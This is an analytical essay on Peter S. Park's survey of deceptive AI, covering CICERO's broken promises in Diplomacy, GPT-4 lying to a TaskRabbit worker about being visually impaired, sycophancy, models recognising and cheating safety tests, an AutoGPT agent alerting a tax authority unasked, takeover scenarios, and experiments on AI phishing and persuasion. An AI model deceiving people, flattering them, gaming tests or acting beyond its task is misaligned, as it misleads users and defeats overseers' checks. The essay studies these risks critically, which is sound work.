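# Peter S. Park's account of the risks posed by deceptive AI systems

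## Peter S. Park's survey and its definition of deception

Peter S. Park is a mathematician who studies the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). After completing a PhD at Harvard in 2023, he joined the Tegmark Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a postdoctoral fellow in "AI existential safety", the study of whether AI could wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. His contributor profile on The Conversation also lists him as director of the nonprofit StakeOut.AI.

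In August 2023 Park and four coauthors, Simon Goldstein, Aidan O'Gara, Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks, released *AI Deception*, a survey arguing that a range of AI systems had already learned to deceive people. The journal Patterns published it in May 2024. The survey covers game-playing programs and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. It sorts the resulting dangers into malicious use, structural effects on society and loss of control. Much of the criticism of the survey concerns its definition of deception.

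### A quarrel over a board game

The project began as a critique of a claim about CICERO, an AI system that Meta presented in 2022 for playing the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players each run a European power, negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and their promises are not binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) reported that CICERO had played 40 online games, sent 5,277 messages and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. They also called it "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Park told Courthouse News that this description struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". He doubted that such a strong player could be largely honest, because betraying an ally at the right moment wins games of Diplomacy.

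Park, Chen and Hendrycks pursued the critique first. According to the contribution statement in *AI Deception*, it grew into a general survey largely at Hendrycks's suggestion. Goldstein and O'Gara joined at that point, and Park and Goldstein shared the lead.

Meta's CICERO has a planning module that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. Each message starts from an "intent", a set of moves for CICERO and the recipient. Meta taught the language model to link intents to words by labelling its training messages with a second model, which had been trained only on situations where players seemed to be truthful about their orders. During play, the intent for the current turn was the move CICERO actually planned to make.

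As Bakhtin and colleagues describe it, CICERO recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, then followed the latest plan regardless of what it had told people earlier. Its intended moves for later turns came from a model that imitated human players. Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's makers, wrote on Twitter that it would "never intentionally backstab", since its messages matched what it "currently plans" to do. This claim covers only the plan CICERO had when it sent a message, which it could later change.

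### What the transcripts show

The most serious exchange in *AI Deception* comes from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to come to England's aid against any such invasion. After England had accepted the promise, CICERO let Germany know that the attack could go ahead. Park and his coauthors call this premeditated. They argue that CICERO could not simply have changed its mind, because it had settled the plan with Germany before it made the promise. In their summary of the work, they add that CICERO won this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

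In other transcripts, CICERO broke agreements. As France again, it accepted a demilitarized zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human playing Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The oddest case came after CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

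Meta did not dispute any of this. In AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us*, Meta said that CICERO was "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. That answers a worry about deployment but does not address the charge about honesty.

The transcripts show that CICERO's messages gave human players false beliefs, sometimes to its own advantage. But Park and his coauthors picked a handful of exchanges out of thousands of messages, so the transcripts can't show how often this happened, which is what the claim that CICERO was "largely honest" is about. They also don't prove intent, even in the England case, where premeditation is the natural reading. Meta had experts rate sample messages in 126 situations, before any filtering, and the experts judged about 93 percent of them consistent with CICERO's plan. The filters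 may not have caught every message that departed from the plan. The promise to England could have been one of those messages, or it could have come from the human-imitating model that supplied intents for later turns.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, provided the missing count of broken commitments. They ran 24 new games, each with two to four paid human players and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats, and told the humans in advance that a bot was playing. The researchers used a parser to convert messages into stated moves, then compared these with each player's final orders. They counted a commitment as broken when a player committed to a move and then did not make it. CICERO broke commitments in 0.76 percent of its messages to humans. Humans did so in 1.2 percent of their messages to CICERO and 1.5 percent of their messages to one another.

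The players had the opposite impression. They marked 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from people. But they were poor judges, and caught only five of the lies that humans told one another. CICERO was also less persuasive than humans. It succeeded in 10.9 percent of its attempts to talk a human into a different move, while humans succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts with each other. Yet it won 20 of the 24 games. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins through tactics and that its deception and persuasion remain limited.

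Another of their experiments bears on whether lying won CICERO the game against England. In 180 games among copies of CICERO, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers, the territories that decide the game, while being assigned France instead of Russia added 2.8. Communication may matter more against people, but Park's general explanation, that AI systems deceive because deception turned out to be the best way to do well at their training task, looks doubtful for CICERO, the program that prompted the survey.

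The count also has flaws. About half of the broken commitments that the detector flagged were false alarms, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. It looked back only one message and could detect only false statements about particular moves, not false alliances, so it would have missed much of the plot against England. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore give decent evidence against the survey's description of CICERO as an "expert liar" when it comes to promises about moves, but little evidence about slower schemes.

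### A definition without beliefs or intentions

On the traditional philosophical account, to lie is to say something you believe to be false, intending your listener to believe it. Applying this account to a machine raises the question of whether machines believe or intend anything. *AI Deception* avoids that question by defining deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" when this serves some end other than telling the truth. It uses the term "learned deception" for behavior of this kind that an AI system picks up in training.

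To apply Park's definition, an observer has to check whether people come away with false beliefs, whether this happens regularly, and whether the pattern is explained by the system optimizing for some outcome other than truth, such as winning or pleasing. Park and his coauthors say their interest is "more behavioral than philosophical". In their view, if a person who behaved this way would count as deceptive, the risk is there whatever is going on inside the system.

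One of the survey's examples shows why its definition of deception doesn't require a system to be aware that it is misleading anyone. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding behavior that human reviewers approved of. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which looked to the reviewers like a successful grasp. The program had no awareness of the reviewers, but it still gave them a false belief, and their approval reinforced the behavior.

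A chatbot that once gets the date of a battle wrong gives the user a false belief, but this is not deception under the survey's definition, because no outcome other than the truth explains the mistake. Park and his coauthors exclude such "confabulations", as well as deepfakes, where a human does the deceiving. The distinction is less clear when the error is regular. A language model learns to predict how text continues, which is a different goal from accuracy, so Park and his coauthors do count it as deception if the model keeps repeating a myth because people keep writing it down.

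CICERO's betrayal of England easily meets two parts of the definition, since England believed something false and CICERO's goal of winning explains why. It is harder to establish that the deception was "systematic". Broken promises in fewer than one message in a hundred could still form a pattern if they came just when an attack was advantageous, but neither the selected transcripts nor the later count shows whether they did.

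### Four kinds of deception in language models

Park and his coauthors distinguish four kinds of deception in LLMs. The first is strategic deception, in which the system has reasoned that deceiving serves a goal. In one experiment they cite, a burglar asked which room held the expensive item, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, pointed to the wrong room 98.33 percent of the time.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true. Imitation means repeating the errors and biases of the training text, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The survey also classes "sandbagging" as imitation, using the word for giving worse answers to users who seem less educated. (The word now usually refers to deliberate underperformance on tests.) Unfaithful reasoning means giving an explanation that does not reflect what produced the answer. In one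 study, a model had to say who had committed a crime. It cited details of the story to justify its choice, but changing the characters' race and gender changed its answer.

Park and his coauthors concede that only strategic deception is a textbook case, since in the other cases the system may not "know" that it is misleading anyone. Their definition is broad enough to include sycophancy. A chatbot that regularly agrees when users insist on false claims pleases them and strengthens their false beliefs, which counts as deception whether or not the model represents the claims as false. The survey's main example of sycophancy is less convincing. A model tended to support gun control when told that the user was a Democrat, but that is an opinion, and it is hard to say what false belief the user takes away from it, except perhaps that the chatbot is impartial.

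The best-known example of strategic deception is GPT-4's lie to a hired worker. ARC Evals, at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested the model for OpenAI and logged the test in *The TaskRabbit example*. The evaluators told GPT-4 in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and that it should hire a human to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a fake name, Mary Brown, and a login for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. A researcher carried out the model's browser commands by hand.

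The worker opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and wrote in its reasoning that it could delegate this to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs but the worker could. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one. A second CAPTCHA then appeared, and the worker asked, half joking, whether they were dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

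The human hint was about whom to ask for help, and GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. *AI Deception* reports this fairly, disclosing that GPT-4 had hints and was not fully autonomous. But its statement that there were "no suggestions to lie" needs qualifying, because the fake name had presented the model as human from the start. The lie also achieved less than most retellings imply. The worker had solved one CAPTCHA before asking the question, and the next one had timed out by the time GPT-4 went to submit the solution.

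This case is the closest of the four to the traditional idea of a lie, since the model wrote down its purpose before acting on it. But it is a single run and cannot show a pattern. The written reasoning also may not prove intent, because such reasoning can misdescribe what produced the output, a problem the survey itself covers in its fourth category.

### Objections to the definition

When Patterns published the survey, British academics commented on it in a Science Media Centre round-up for journalists, *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh said words such as "sycophancy" and "betrayal" are misleading because AI systems optimize with whatever options they have and have no concept of deceiving. He added that bluffing is part of poker and backstabbing is part of Diplomacy, and that human players know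 this.

The second point is sound, but it bears only on whether CICERO did anything wrong. England's player held a false belief regardless of what the rules allow. Meta had also volunteered a stricter standard than the rules of the game, and Park set out to check CICERO against that standard. Park also replies that abilities developed for games can end up in other products, but gives no example of this happening with CICERO.

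Park and his coauthors had answered the complaint about vocabulary roughly nine months earlier, in the survey's appendix. They first argue that AI systems may really have beliefs and goals. Functionalism, a leading view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, so a system made of silicon could have one. They acknowledge that stricter theories also require particular kinds of inner representation, which today's systems may lack. Their second argument does not depend on AI systems having beliefs or goals. If LLMs only play roles, as some researchers hold, the claim becomes that they can learn to adopt deceptive roles. If they are "stochastic parrots" that predict words without understanding them, as others hold, one can still test whether the predicted words leave people with true or false beliefs.

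The second reply is stronger, and it persuaded Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, who told the Science Media Centre that the authors had taken care to avoid attributing human qualities to machines. Given their definition, he found the case convincing and the result "entirely unsurprising", since deception helps players win these games and is common in the plots of the books that LLMs learn from. But Park and his coauthors do not always keep to their own neutral terms. They also use phrases such as "expert liar" and "bald-faced lies", which imply the intentions that their definition was designed to leave out.

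Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London objected that the definition covers only the AI system and leaves out the people who set its goals. He asked who is more deceptive, the program trained to excel at Diplomacy or Meta, the company that "tried to persuade us" it wouldn't lie to win. Park and his coauthors would probably agree with him about Meta, since they accuse it of getting a false claim published in the journal Science. But he is right that the definition is incomplete, because it can be used to identify deceptive behavior but not to decide who is responsible for it.

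Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham wanted more detail about the safeguards. Without it, he said, a reader cannot tell whether an AI system broke through the limits its programmers had set or the limits were too loose. Bakhtin and colleagues provide much of that detail for CICERO, and it points mostly to loose limits. Meta tied each message to CICERO's current plan for the current turn, but had no comparable safeguard for promises about later turns. The safeguard also did not apply to questions unrelated to moves, such as where CICERO had been for ten minutes. Several of the survey's examples involve things the safeguard did not cover. The survey therefore overstates how well CICERO illustrates an AI system defeating an attempt to make it honest. CICERO better illustrates developers overestimating what their attempt covered.

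In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion by LLMs, Jones and Bergen (2024) identify another drawback of defining deception without reference to the mind. They write that definitions like Park's avoid philosophical difficulties but risk losing the means to distinguish one sort of misleading behavior from another. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can tell the truth when it has reason to and deceives selectively when it benefits from doing so. This test is still behavioral, but it is stricter than Park's. A model that repeats the knuckle myth to everybody doesn't meet it. GPT-4's lie might, but somebody would have to rerun the conversation with nothing to gain from lying and see whether the answer changed.

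This difference matters for the survey's later argument. A chatbot that flatters its users or repeats their myths could mislead many people, but that does not bring it closer to escaping human control. To escape control, a system would have to deceive selectively, especially when someone is testing it.

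## The argument for three kinds of risk

*AI Deception* traces its three risks to different kinds of deception. People who want to do harm can exploit any ability to deceive that an AI system has. Sycophancy and imitation would gradually change society by shaping what ordinary users believe. Strategic deception could help an AI system escape human control. In each case, Park and his coauthors have decent evidence that AI systems deceive, but much less evidence for the steps from deception to harm.

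### Malicious use

Park and his coauthors regard malicious use as the most immediate risk. Their main example is fraud. They argue that deceptive AI lets a criminal target a great many people with scams tailored to each victim. Tailoring a scam by hand takes labor, so it is profitable only when the victim has a lot to lose.

Some invented figures show why the cost matters. Suppose a fraudster writes to 1,000 people, 1 percent of them fall for the scam, and each victim loses $500. The scheme brings in $5,000. If tailoring each message by hand costs $10, the fraudster spends $10,000 and loses money. If a language model does the same job for $0.10 a message, the cost falls to $100 and the fraudster clears $4,900. The messages don't have to get any more convincing for this to happen. At ten cents each, the fraudster breaks even with one victim in 5,000. (The sum leaves out other costs, such as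 answering replies and moving the money, which AI may not reduce as much.)

The survey supports the early steps of the argument with press reports that criminals had used AI to imitate the voices of victims' relatives and business associates, to extort people with sexual deepfakes, and to produce phishing emails and web pages quickly and cheaply. The claim that fraud as a whole will increase is an inference, though the survey quotes a senior FBI official who expected the same.

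This evidence may not fit the survey's own definition of deception, which excludes deepfakes. A cloned voice reading out a criminal's script looks like the same sort of case. Learned deception matters more when the model runs the conversation itself and answers the victim's doubts as they come up. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) later provided better evidence for that risk. In the study, a model told to argue for wrong quiz answers misled people more often than human persuaders with a financial incentive did. Park was one of the study's 40 authors.

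The survey makes a similar argument about elections. An AI system could produce fake news articles, divisive posts and deepfake videos tailored to individual voters, or impersonate election officials and send out false voting instructions. The survey relies largely on forecasts, including one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said he was "nervous" about AI's effect on future elections. It includes no measurements of whether tailored falsehoods change votes, the most important step in the argument. False voting instructions are a simpler threat because a voter who believes the wrong date will miss the election whichever candidate they prefer.

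Terrorist recruitment involves the most steps and has the least support. An AI system would search people's online behavior for signs that they were open to extremism, approach them posing as a sympathetic human, and gradually escalate to more violent propaganda. The survey adds that AI may also make attacks easier to plan. As evidence that online radicalization can end in violence, it cites the suspect in the Toronto van attack, who said that "incels", an online subculture of men hostile to women, had radicalized him. That case involved people influencing people, and the survey infers that AI could take over the recruiter's part. The inference seems reasonable for the friendly conversation, but picking out susceptible people is a different ability that doesn't depend on deception.

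### Structural effects

Structural effects can arise without anyone intending harm. The survey's first example is persistent false beliefs. Users may be less inclined to check what a sycophantic chatbot tells them because they want it to be true. As people come to use chatbots as encyclopedias, the myths that models pick up by imitation could become entrenched. Park and his coauthors contrast this with Wikipedia, where human moderators correct errors.

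Park and his coauthors have evidence that models of the time were sycophantic and repeated myths. GPT-4 answered fewer than 60 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly on a test of common misconceptions. They infer that users check claims less and that the errors persist. The argument also needs a comparison with what people would otherwise have believed. The survey does not consider that a chatbot that repeats one myth and corrects three others could leave its users better informed than before.

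Models matched their answers to users' apparent politics, and the survey infers that this sycophancy may also increase political polarization by making those users more extreme. What the survey calls sandbagging could divide users by education. Models answered less accurately when the user's profile described someone "very uneducated", so more and less educated users might over time come to hold different beliefs and even different values. In both cases the researchers measured the models' answers but did not track whether users' opinions changed, and agreement could just as easily leave those opinions as they were.

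Park and his colleagues use "enfeeblement" to mean people handing decisions over to AI and challenging it less. They argue that flattery makes people more deferential, and cite psychological research on ingratiation between humans. They also cite some direct evidence on misplaced trust from an experiment with chess-playing assistants, in which people followed the advice of a confident but untrustworthy AI even when a trustworthy one was also advising them. This is the best-supported of the structural effects, although the chess experiment is far from showing that a society would stop making its own decisions.

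The last structural effect concerns management. Successors to CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, might advise politicians and executives. If these programs favored deceptive strategies, they could make business and politics more dishonest without anyone asking for that. The only evidence here is that programs deceive in games. Park infers that such programs will become advisers, that they will still deceive in that role, and that their clients will follow the advice.

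Anthony Cohn, an academic who commented for the Science Media Centre, accepted polarization and antisocial management as real risks. He recommended the kind of "healthy distrust" people already have toward strangers and commercial media. That would help, but according to the survey, sycophancy weakens this distrust.

### Loss of control

According to the survey, an AI system can escape control only if it acquires a goal its developers did not intend, passes their safety tests anyway, and then gains power.

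The survey cites, as evidence of unintended goals, experiments in which trained systems pursued something other than what their makers wanted. It also describes a case involving AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task on its own. A user asked it to research tax advisers marketing an improper avoidance scheme. It did so, and then tried, without being asked, to alert the British tax authority. But the program hid nothing, and its action hardly threatened human interests.

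The survey calls the next step "cheating the safety test" and compares it to Volkswagen's programming of its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. The main evidence is a simulation of evolution in which researchers eliminated digital organisms that multiplied too fast in a test. The survivors slowed down only while the test was running. They didn't need to understand the test, because it eliminated the organisms that failed to slow down.

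To cheat strategically on a test, a language model would have to recognize when it was being tested. In 2023 Park and his coauthors reported that models could answer questions about their own training and use technical details of the process to identify when they were being trained. They warned that future models could also learn to tell a test from real use. That has since happened. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behavior. If they do so to hide something, passing a test could be worse than never taking it. Park said in a press release, published by Scimex as *Byte-size lies* (2024), that cheated tests can give people "a false sense of security".

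The survey then describes how a system could gain power after its release, including through the economy. If companies build AI systems that outperform people at most work, those systems may end up deciding how society uses most of its resources. They could then lobby politicians with selective information, fund misleading research and manipulate the legal system, as wealthy people have long done. The humans officially in charge would become figureheads. In this scenario, people hand over the economy openly because AI does the work better, and deception later helps prevent them from taking it back.

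The other routes are persuasion and coercion. Persuasion might work through AI companions, media campaigns or even AI-led religions. Park and his coauthors mention a church service in Germany that was generated by ChatGPT and attended by hundreds of people. Coercion covers violence, threats and economic pressure, and they cite Iraq's use of model tanks in the First Gulf War to show that deception helps in a fight. They argue that an AI system might seek power because survival and influence over people are useful for almost any goal. They support this with an experiment on text-based games, but the takeover of a real society is entirely an inference.

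In an interview with El País, *Why it is so dangerous for AI to learn how to lie* (2024), Park said his biggest fear was a superintelligent AI using deception to build an "ever-growing coalition of human allies". It would eventually use them to take power, for a goal that nobody would discover until afterwards. He also said that such an AI, like the rich, would be expert at long-term plans for gaining power by deceit. Courthouse News illustrated his concern with an AI system that is told to reduce traffic congestion and might decide that the best long-term solution is to seize all self-driving vehicles and run them off the road.

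The traffic example has little to do with deception. The harm comes from a badly specified goal, and the system would need to deceive people only to hide its plan until it could act. The comparison with the rich explains more, but it also gives a reason for doubt, because rich people have rich rivals, and courts and journalists limit what they can get away with. An AI system would have to outmaneuver all of these at once, which is presumably why Park specifies a superintelligent one.

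The coalition seems meant to give software the people it needs to act in the physical world. Christiano made a similar argument in November 2026. Gibbs reports him saying that an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. The public might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing AI. Both men assume a system that already aims to undermine human control, so neither argument shows that a system will have that aim.

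### Why threatened groups fail to unite

All of this assumes that people would not band together to stop it. Park and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had addressed that assumption in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023). They observed that AI was already taking work from artists, actors and writers while most other workers did little to help them, and they built a mathematical model to explain why.

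In the model, a "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people, and an "AI replacement movement" wants no such restrictions. The pro-human movement has m parts and the AI replacement movement has n. They fight a series of battles, each between one part from each side. The pro-human movement wins if it gets n battles ahead and loses if it falls m battles behind.

Each side divides its strength equally among its parts. If the replacement movement is s times as strong overall, the odds against the pro-human movement in any one battle are x = sm/n. Its chance of winning the whole conflict is then

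q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)),

or m/(m+n) when x equals 1.

Splitting up makes each part of the pro-human movement weaker, but it also lets the movement lose more battles before it is defeated. Suppose the opponent has two parts and is twice as strong overall as the movement. The movement then wins 33 percent of the time if it is united, 20 percent if it is split in two, and only 6 percent if it is split in four. If the opponent is half as strong as the movement, two parts do slightly better than one, winning 80 percent of the time rather than 76. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best once the opponent is strong enough.

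They then ask whether the members would agree to unite. To unite, each member must give up an amount c now, and victory brings a benefit b in every later period. A member who discounts the future at a rate r values the total of those benefits at b/(e^r − 1). Any member can veto the merger, and a selfish member will do so unless the increase in q, multiplied by that value, is greater than c. In the example above, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning by about 13 percentage points. A member with a discount rate of 0.05 a year would give up as much as 2.6 years of benefits for this, but only about a fifth of a year's at a rate of 0.5.

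Park and Tegmark give five reasons why members of a group fail to unite against an opponent. Myopic members discount the future too heavily, and naive members underestimate what they stand to lose. "Collaborationists" expect to gain from the opponent's victory. Defeatists think the opponent is too strong for unity to help, while complacent members think it is too weak for unity to be needed.

Park and Tegmark think the digital artists who dismissed the threat from image generators as overblown in 2022 were complacent. The technology improved sharply within a year. They cite the Writers Guild of America as an example of acting in time, because it won protections against AI after a 146-day strike. They also cite Napoleon, who in 1796–97 beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians with 38,000 troops by separating the two armies and defeating them in turn.

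These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Park and Tegmark picked conflicts in which division led to defeat. A real test would also count the divided movements that won. Park and Tegmark also assume that the opponent is much stronger. Calling people "collaborationists" somewhat prejudges whether they are wrong about their own interests, since some workers may gain from AI.

The opponents in the model are companies and their backers, and no AI system deceives anyone. The model is relevant to the survey because it offers a reason why people might let AI take over the economy with little resistance. It also suggests how the coalition Park fears could form. An AI system would not need to win over everyone if it could persuade some people that they would profit from its success and others that resisting was pointless.

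### Is loss of control too speculative?

Michael Rovatsos, the Edinburgh professor who objected to the survey's vocabulary, also told the Science Media Centre that its discussion of long-term effects was "highly speculative" and relied on many additional assumptions. He did not dispute the argument about malicious use, and wanted such uses to be illegal. But he doubted that an ability to deceive would lead to a loss of control if developers designed their systems rigorously enough. He added that developers do not currently do so, and that companies release systems without the necessary checks.

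With that last concession, Rovatsos accepts much of Park's argument. The remaining disagreement is about whether sufficiently rigorous design is possible. Park told El País that, given the current state of science, "no one can reliably train large language models not to deceive". If he is right, the safeguard Rovatsos relies on does not yet exist.

In 2024, AFP reported that Park had responded to people who call him a doomsayer by saying that calm makes sense only if "AI deceptive capabilities will stay at around current levels". He thought this unlikely, and the evidence has favored him on that point. But his answer leaves out other possible reasons for calm, such as AI systems becoming better at deceiving without becoming more inclined to do it, or developers getting better at catching them.

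How much a system's capability matters depends on the risk. Capability is nearly enough for malicious use, because criminals already have the motive. Structural effects depend more on how models habitually behave. A more capable chatbot could flatter its users less if its developers trained it to, although the survey cites a finding that larger models were more sycophantic. Loss of control has the most additional requirements, because the system must also have a goal that conflicts with human interests and an opportunity to pursue it undetected. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a later survey, also treats capability as only one of three conditions for deception, alongside an incentive and an outside trigger.

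So greater ability alone would not establish the risk of losing control, but that doesn't make the risk negligible. Suppose loss of control takes five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. These invented figures give a 17 percent chance of the whole sequence, which is alarming when the outcome could be human extinction. At 10 percent a step, the chance falls to one in 100,000. Neither Park and his coauthors nor Rovatsos gives such estimates, so calling the argument speculative does not settle how worried we should be.

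### Remedies

Park and his coauthors want regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" by default, two categories in the European Union's AI Act. Unacceptable risk means a ban, and Park told Scimex's readers that high-risk status was the fallback if a ban proved politically infeasible. The survey also calls for "bot-or-not" laws, which would make chatbots identify themselves as AI and require labels on AI-generated images, and for research on detecting deception, for example by comparing a model's output with its internal representation of what is true. Detection matters most for loss of control, because the survey also proposes that developers delay release until "reliable safety tests" prove a system trustworthy, and a system that can cheat on such tests makes them unreliable. The EU has since adopted much of what Park asked for on disclosure.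 According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, since August 2, 2026 people there must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), so that duty now applies to them too. Disclosure should make honest companies' chatbots easier to recognize, but fraudsters can ignore the rules. The rules for high-risk systems are further behind because the EU postponed them in a package of amendments, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains.

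## What controlled experiments show

The survey inferred most of the harm to people from the outputs of AI systems. Researchers have since run randomized experiments on several of the steps it had to assume. Because participants are randomly assigned to use the AI system or not, a difference between the groups can be attributed to the system rather than to the kind of person who uses it. These experiments don't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary life, and researchers have to follow up with participants to learn whether it lasts.

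### Phishing and romance scams

The survey's discussion of fraud relied on press reports that criminals were using AI to write phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether such emails work. They recruited 101 people around universities, offering $5 and telling them to expect targeted marketing emails. The participants did not know the study was about phishing. Each received one of four kinds of email, chosen at random.

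An ordinary phishing email, adapted from spam, got 12 percent of its recipients to click. Emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself got 54 percent to click, the same as an email by human experts. Letting a person improve the AI's work raised the click rate only to 56 percent.

With about 25 people in each group, the AI's true advantage over ordinary phishing could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 65 percentage points. The AI tied with the human experts, but they did different tasks. The experts sent their whole group a single email offering a research collaboration, while the AI tool looked up each recipient's projects and colleagues and wrote to them individually. A human fraudster would find this research too slow, so the AI had the advantage the survey predicted. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable with a large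 enough audience, but that figure comes from an economic model, not observed profits.

Personalization probably explains some of the result. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails, and the more personalized ones tended to arouse less suspicion. But people may click on emails they would rate as suspicious, or not click on ones they would trust. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which varied the amount of workplace detail in simulated phishing messages, warns against using survey answers about clicking to estimate how often real phishing succeeds. Heiding's smaller experiment is more informative here because it counted clicks.

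AI can also help defend against phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it detected 97 percent of them without wrongly flagging a legitimate email. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flags one legitimate email in twenty would have about a 40 percent chance of flagging none of those 18.

Romance scams, unlike phishing, require weeks of conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages for a week with what they believed were two human partners, one of which was an LLM. Participants reported more trust in the LLM and complied with 46 percent of its requests, against 18 percent for the human operators. The sample was very small, and the experiment covered the trust-building part of a scam but not the theft. Still, it tested something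 close to the risk described in the survey, a model that carries out the deception itself over many days. Three widely used content filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because befriending someone looks harmless.

### Persuasion toward truth and falsehood

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues measured deception more directly because the researchers knew the right answers. Of its 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

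| Who was persuading | Correct answers when arguing for the truth | Correct answers when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |
| Human with a financial incentive | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question of the quiz and shrank by roughly a point with each question after that. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude less often afterwards, which didn't happen with human persuaders. This is encouraging, but someone who doesn't know enough to catch any of the model's falsehoods may never become suspicious.

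The survey offered forecasts about elections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed LLMs to argue for a given side of one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that side on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the treatment moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. When the researchers surveyed some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

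Park and colleagues had expected much of the danger to come from tailoring messages to individuals. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the model information about the person made it more persuasive by less than half a point on average. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points over just telling it to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, around the level of GPT-4o, so a political campaign wouldn't need access to the best systems.

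The extra persuasion came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the newer of two versions of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that a system designed to be as persuasive as possible would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

This largely fits Park's definition of deception, since the system spreads falsehoods while pursuing agreement. But the falsehoods may not be what changes people's minds. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasive models made more claims of every kind, and many of the additional claims were wrong. A more honest model might therefore be just as persuasive.

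None of these experiments measured votes. Participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such conversations in ordinary life. The experiments show that AI can shift opinions when people engage with it. The survey's claim about elections also requires that voters engage, and that the shift lasts until polling day despite everything else they hear.

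Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. Liu and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which dialogue with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, including ones about vaccines and the moon landings. Their own second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and a quiz that included questions on conspiracies and finance. People answered 75 percent of questions correctly when working alone, 84 percent when DeepSeek argued for the truth, and 58 percent when it argued for falsehoods. The loss was nearly twice the gain, though a 75 percent baseline leaves much more room to fall than to rise.

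These results suggest that more persuasive AI does not necessarily lead people to hold more false beliefs. In all of these experiments, humans chose which way the model would argue. The experiments are therefore good evidence about malicious use, where a criminal makes the same choice, but poor evidence about what models do when nobody has told them to mislead.

### Flattery and false confidence

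Sycophancy is a better test of that, because it can arise without a malicious user. The survey's findings on political sycophancy and on worse answers for less educated users came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues. The users in those tests were invented, so no real person's beliefs were affected.

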